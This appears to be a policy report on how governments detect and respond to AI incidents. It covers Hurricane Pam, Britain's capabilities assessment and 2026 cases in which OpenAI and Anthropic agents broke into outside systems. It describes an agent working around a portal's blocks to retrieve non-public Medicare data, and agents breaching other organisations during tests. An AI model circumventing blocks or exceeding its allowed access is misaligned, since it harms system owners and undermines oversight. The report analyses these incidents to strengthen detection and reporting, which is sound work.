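State officials had started planning in 1999, after a real hurricane narrowly missed New Orleans, and asked FEMA for money the following year. The money for an exercise arrived in 2004, leaving planners about six weeks to prepare. Planners normally write a plan and then test it, but this time they used the exercise to write the plan. They cut six subjects, including evacuation before the storm, because FEMA considered their proposal too expensive. FEMA witnesses said that other studies and plans already covered evacuation.

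The Pam scenario was accurate in many respects. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006), testimony by the head of the company that ran the exercise, compares its predictions with Katrina's actual effects. The scenario predicted 10 to 20 feet of water in New Orleans, and some areas did flood to 20 feet. It predicted that about 234,000 buildings would be destroyed, and Katrina destroyed about 250,000 homes. The largest error was in deaths. Planners expected more than 60,000, while officials had counted about 1,100 in Louisiana by January 2006, with more than 3,000 people still missing. One reason is that over 80% of residents left before Katrina, compared with 36% in the scenario.

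Some of the plan worked. Rescuers used an idea from the exercise, taking people to the nearest high ground so that boats and helicopters could go straight back for others. They also set up two of the three medical centres the planners had proposed. Beriwal believes the exercise saved lives, although she has an interest in saying so. State and local officials also defended it, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006).

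However, no level of government had arranged the buses by the time Katrina reached land, even though planners had known for years that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport of their own. FEMA postponed a follow-up workshop in September 2004 because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel expenses. When participants finally discussed transport in late July 2005, they reported that their planning for buses and passengers was less than 10% complete. The city had reserved buses but didn't have enough qualified drivers. The participants agreed that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be ready 50 hours before a storm arrived. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina reached land.

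The exercise had identified the right capability, and even the right quantity. But the plan gave the job of providing buses to "Local/State/Federal", so no single official had to do it. The 50-hour deadline depended on a future storm, and the plan set no calendar date for hiring the drivers. Nobody had practised the plan either; Beriwal testified that Katrina was its first test. Further work depended on funding for each workshop, and the planners never reached several subjects, including communications and command and control.

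These failures suggest that any priority from a scenario exercise should have a named owner, a deadline, a drill and a revision date. These wouldn't have guaranteed a good response to Katrina, but an official personally responsible for finding 1,200 drivers by 1 June 2005 would at least have known about the shortage in May.

### Britain's capabilities assessment

Britain already tests its response capabilities against its worst-case planning assumptions in the *National Capabilities Assessment*, which covered 23 capabilities in 2026. For the first time, the Cabinet Office set up a dedicated team to challenge the assessment, with support from the Government Office for Science.

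The government has also assessed local emergency services and councils. A 2024 pilot covered evacuation, community resilience and local coordination, and the government has since added subjects including floods, animal disease, fuel shortages, telecoms and cyber attacks. None of the published subjects is specifically about AI. The Cabinet Office's 2026 progress report discusses AI mainly as a longer-term challenge that affects jobs, trust and cyber attacks.

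Mengesha and colleagues think their method fits well in the national assessment, because the assessment already tests capabilities and lacks only AI scenarios. Officials could add a few without building anything new, and check whether the 23 capabilities would be enough. Without them, the assessment may never cover loss of control, which the national register leaves out.

How does the British system do on the four points from Hurricane Pam?

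Each risk has a lead department, but Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out which AI capabilities the government needs across departments. The problem may extend beyond AI, since the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy reported "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments were responsible for which parts of national security.

Government would need a drill for an AI emergency comparable to PEGASUS, the pandemic exercise, though probably smaller. PEGASUS had three main days and involved departments, the devolved governments and local responders. Its early findings went into a pandemic strategy in March 2026, and the Cabinet Office plans to publish a full report in winter 2026.

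The published evidence is weakest on deadlines. The Cabinet Office says it is "actively addressing the systemic findings" of the 2026 assessment, but the assessment is internal, and the progress report gives neither the findings nor dates for fixing them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the findings could show an enemy which capabilities are weak. The government could still tell a parliamentary committee in private how many gaps it found and how many it has closed.

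*Revision.* Officials continuously update their assessments of the underlying risks and publish a progress report on the resilience plan. Mengesha and colleagues also propose that governments revisit the scenarios and ratings whenever an agreed warning sign appears. Such reviews matter for AI because a rating of what officials can improvise could be out of date within months.

With all four attached, the entry for the computing cut-off might look like this:

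> The government must be able to cut off an AI system from rented computers, at home or abroad. The director of AI security at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is responsible for this priority. The legal power must be in force, and agreements signed with two other countries, by 31 December 2027. Drills take place every six months with a real cloud provider and no advance notice to the duty officer. The priority is revised every January, and within 30 days of any confirmed case of an AI system running outside its developer's control.

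The post and the dates are invented, and the deadline might be too ambitious for a new law. But a member of Parliament could ask the director in June 2027 how many agreements she had signed.

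## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about government detection?

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI got into non-public parts of an Australian government website. No official noticed, and the government found out only when OpenAI emailed it in September. Almost 100 pages of messages, which a minister later tabled in parliament, show what officials did with that email. Outsiders can therefore follow a real warning through a government, much as Wasil and colleagues followed imaginary ones in 2024.

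### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had assigned the agent to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the sequence of events, drawing on the tabled messages. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal where researchers normally look up statistical totals about Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks and retrieved both public and non-public data.

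OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence that the models had reached patient records. The agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

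Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact of the breach "relatively minor", Information Age reported, although Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable". The case is still a fair test of detection, because OpenAI found the breach by going through old records, and nothing in the timeline suggests that it would have found a more harmful one any sooner. The agency might have noticed sooner if the agent had deleted data or shut something down.

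The government at first understated the extent of the breach. On 24 September Marles said the agent's dealings with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. OpenAI then disclosed that agents had retrieved configuration information from a Victorian health reporting system, TechRadar reports. It later added a New South Wales service that records past fires to the list. By the October hearing, the total was at least five federal and state websites. Officials seem to have relied on OpenAI to tell them both that the problem existed and how far it went.

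### Where the time went

Dates below are in Australian time. Many reports date the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States. Mixing the two time zones can make a delay look a day longer than it was.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal before dawn | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
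| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security and intelligence agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |
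| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

Nobody at OpenAI or in the government knew about the breach for the first 54 days. This failure of *detection* took up about 61% of the 88 days before the Australian Signals Directorate heard. OpenAI found the breach only because its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which led the company to search billions of past test and training runs for similar behaviour.

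OpenAI knew about the breach for the next 29 days before the government did. Strictly, this delay is also part of detection, but it has a different remedy, so this report calls it *notification*. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the inquiry that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

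According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, Marles travelled to California during those weeks and met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to discuss working together on advanced AI. OpenAI's security team had already written up the breach, though Altman may not have known about it. Marles did not learn of it at the meeting, which shows that a minister can meet the head of an AI company without hearing about an incident the company has already documented.

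The last five days were a delay in *escalation*. OpenAI had written to a mailbox that the public uses to report security flaws. It labelled the email a "security vulnerability", offered a briefing and signed off "Best". Staff at Services Australia found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily sweep of the inbox on a Friday afternoon. They started checking whether the flaw was real on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday.

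Checking the flaw first is sensible when a researcher reports a weakness. But OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already used the weakness, so the more urgent questions were what the agent had taken and which other systems it had entered. Those questions were for people outside the agency, and several of the offices that would have asked them didn't get the news for another four days.

During the five days, the staff were also fixing the flaw, and two of those days were a weekend. The nine days it took to get from the email to the prime minister's office did no known harm. But that could be too long in the research scenario by Wasil and colleagues, where an AI system could overtake human scientists within days.

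### Why did government systems miss it?

Albanese promised that the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review, and its *Terms of Reference* covered reporting duties, escalation, information sharing and the security of government networks. On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents.

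The public therefore has no official explanation, but there are some clues. The portal was a legacy system, and the minister responsible has since asked for its data to move to a better-protected platform. Before the breach, Australia's national auditor, ANAO, had rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents "partly effective". One of the review's recommendations is to shut down or separate systems that don't need an internet connection, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without his company's email.

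The Department of Home Affairs had already warned government agencies in May 2026 that advanced AI was shortening the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it from days to hours. It also told them to fix neglected basics, including old systems, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The warning was right, and agencies had to follow it, but the old portal was still online a few weeks later. An agency needs time to act on such a warning, and it can't learn from an advisory addressed to everyone which of its own systems to deal with first.

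A second official notice came too late. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the Hugging Face attack as a sign of what AI agents could do. Nobody in the Australian government knew that an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal 35 days earlier. The agency also stressed that, in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had deliberately left off its usual safeguards for the test, so the behaviour did "not reflect normal deployment conditions", as quoted in GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. This was accurate but not very reassuring, because the agent in the Medicare portal wasn't in normal deployment either, and the website it entered was real. An agency that worries only about products on sale will overlook the systems that AI companies are still testing.

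### Who noticed the other incidents?

The Medicare case was one of several in 2026 where AI agents broke into outside systems during a company's tests or research tasks. The table compares it with three others.

| Incident | Who first raised the alarm | When a government knew |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, after reviewing old records | 10 September, when the email arrived 83 days later |
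| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, the victim | By 20 July, within about nine days |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic, in a public disclosure | By 30 July, three to four months after the earliest tests |
| New South Wales government system, around the start of October | OpenAI, through live monitoring | Within 48 hours |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and from coverage in Fortune. Hugging Face, the victim, found the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. By then someone had already told the FBI.

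Anthropic's case is more like the Australian one. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Some officials may have heard earlier, so the table gives the latest possible date.

One likely reason Hugging Face noticed its attack and Services Australia didn't is that the attack on Hugging Face was much larger. METR found that about 700 agents took part in it, while the agent in the Medicare portal read some files and stopped. Hugging Face is also a technology company whose staff watch their own systems closely. If size is the main reason, governments should expect to miss small intrusions even when they notice large ones.

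The New South Wales case shows that a company can report a hack quickly if it monitors its models. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off when one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. This let the company warn the state government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI had taken 54 days to find the June breach. The monitoring is voluntary, so OpenAI could reduce it, and other developers may have nothing similar.

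Searching old records is far more expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search about 50 petabytes of data. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and told the inquiry that it had found none. No government could have done these searches, because the companies hold the records. If a developer kept poor logs or deleted them after a month, the evidence would be missing.

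All four incidents in the table came to light, so they can't show how many others did not. The number of known incidents will also rise when companies search harder, even if agents behave no worse.

### Did the list or the scenarios anticipate this?

Canadian analysts wrote their inventory of AI risks three years before these incidents, and Wasil and colleagues wrote their American scenarios two years before. Neither group was writing about Medicare, so this comparison tests two kinds of document and does not measure the quality of Australia's own planning.

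The threats on the inventory's second page all begin with someone who means harm, but nobody meant harm in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI wanted to test its models, and one of the models was looking up a statistic. An official guided by that page would have asked which state or criminal group was behind the intrusion, even though neither was involved.

The analysts came closer on the first page, where they noted that developers didn't fully understand their own systems and that nobody could test them reliably. Both points help explain how a routine research task ended in a break-in. But an official could have accepted both without knowing that an agent might enter a government website by itself, or that the first warning would come from the company that made the agent.

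The research scenario from Wasil and colleagues came even closer. In it, a developer's own system poses a danger while still inside the company, and the government will hear about it only if someone at the company decides to speak. All of this was true of the Medicare breach. Wasil and colleagues had also found that American law didn't require developers to report every danger they noticed. In Australia, the company alone decided whether to disclose.

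But they described far greater harm, from a system that becomes more capable than human scientists and tries to take over. OpenAI's agent, by contrast, got into an old statistics portal using a method the company called unsophisticated.

Wasil and colleagues also imagined that the warning would come from worried employees who could contact officials. In the Australian case, nobody had a warning to pass on for the first 54 days. OpenAI's security team then contacted the government, but through a mailbox meant for the public. Wasil and colleagues had warned of a similar problem, that an employee might not know whom to call.

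So the scenario was mostly right about the route the warning would have to take, though it was wrong about the event. That was roughly the intent, since only the opening of the story was used to test detection.

It is easy to give old documents too much credit for predicting events, though. Suppose a list has 20 broadly worded entries, and each has an independent one in ten chance of seeming to fit any given incident. The probability that at least one entry seems to fit is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, even if the list was written without any foresight. The scenarios have the same problem, since this comparison uses the best-fitting of the eight that Wasil and colleagues described. Nothing in these incidents matches the scenarios in which a foreign state steals a model or a person uses a published model to build a biological weapon.

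Hindsight can also mislead in the other direction, by leading a minister to conclude from the mild incidents of 2026 that the catastrophic scenarios were fantasy. A few months of small incidents are very weak evidence of how likely a rare and much larger one is.

A fairer test is whether officials who acted on a document in 2024 would have heard about the breach sooner. The Canadian inventory contained nothing to act on, but Wasil and colleagues recommended specific detection channels, and each can be compared with the actual delays.

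### Which channels would have shortened the delays?

| Channel proposed in 2024 | 54 days before OpenAI knew | 29 days before OpenAI told the government | Nine days inside government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with employees | No, because nobody knew | Possibly, if officials had spoken to the security team | No |
| Government tests of models | They might have revealed the behaviour in advance | No | No |
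| Company reports | No | Yes, if the law set a deadline and covered this kind of breach | Only if reports went to a central office |
| Whistleblowers | No | Possibly, if someone had objected to the wait | Only if the hotline reached senior officials |
| Open sources | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| Intelligence agencies | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |

None of the six channels would have done much about the longest delay. Interviews, reports and hotlines pass on what people at the company know, and for 54 days they knew nothing. Government testers might have found beforehand that the agent would work around a refusal, but only if OpenAI had given them an internal model without its usual safeguards and they had used the right kind of test. A test that scored only the answer might have given this agent full marks. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation in Sydney, argued in The Straits Times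 that testers should also look at the methods an agent uses.

The live monitoring that OpenAI added later would have helped most. If the company had caught the June breach as fast as it caught the one in New South Wales, it would have saved about 52 of the 54 days. Wasil and colleagues didn't list a developer's monitoring of its own agents as a channel, perhaps because they were looking for ways the government could learn of a threat, and monitoring informs only the company. They did propose government auditors inside AI companies, who could at least have asked whether anyone was watching what the agents did online.

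The 2024 proposals would have shortened the second delay most. If officials had spoken to OpenAI's security team once a month, a conversation would almost certainly have fallen within those 29 days. On average it would have come about halfway through and saved two weeks. A legal deadline of 15 days, the standard one in California's law, would have saved 14 days, a 72-hour deadline 26 days, and a 24-hour deadline 28. But a deadline only helps if the law covers the incident, and a copy of California's law in Australia would probably not have covered the Medicare breach.

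Once the warning had reached government, more channels would not have shortened the nine days it spent there. Something like the AI emergency office that Wasil and colleagues proposed would have helped. OpenAI's email had gone to an inbox that staff checked once a day, but Services Australia already had a round-the-clock security operations centre, whose analysts examined the flaw overnight once they heard about it. A published address for AI companies, connected to that centre and copied to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, may also be a cheaper remedy and could have cut most of the nine days.

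### What have governments changed?

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations. He told reporters that they included a requirement for AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that the people in charge did not intend, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. But the text only asks the government to "consider" reporting with a time limit, and it creates no duty and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Until then companies can choose whether to disclose an incident, according to the Czech magazine Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

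The government also plans an AI safety regulator, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). The regulator would be able to fine companies and independently evaluate their models. Officials will consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Bot Mutiny reported that Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws.

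The proposed reporting rule is usefully broader than the American ones. It would cover misaligned behaviour and "agentic cyber incidents" without mentioning injury or damage, so the Medicare breach would probably count. A further recommendation is to find ways to support reports of near misses, such as by protecting companies that make them. However, this breadth would mean many more reports. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations, and a regulator that received all such reports would need staff who could pick out the few that matter.

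The rule's effect will also depend on when the time limit starts. If it starts when a company discovers an incident, the rule will shorten the 29 days after discovery but not the 54 days before it. It could even discourage companies from looking for incidents, since they would only have to report the ones they found. The government is considering a separate duty to maintain security controls at every stage of development. If that duty included live monitoring of agents under test, it would address the longest delay.

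The government has promised to clarify what its agencies must report and how quickly they must escalate it, according to HeadTopics. That should help with the last nine days, but only if someone recognises the significance of an odd email. The government could test this by sending a scripted message like OpenAI's to several agencies' public mailboxes and timing how long each takes to tell the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

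Australia can't solve the problem alone, because the developers are mostly abroad. In September it joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call for control of the most advanced AI models. The terms of the rapid review also mention work on common international standards for reporting safety incidents. Without such standards, an American company whose agent had entered systems in ten countries might face a different deadline and a different definition of an incident in each, and a country with no reporting rule would still be relying on the company to email it.
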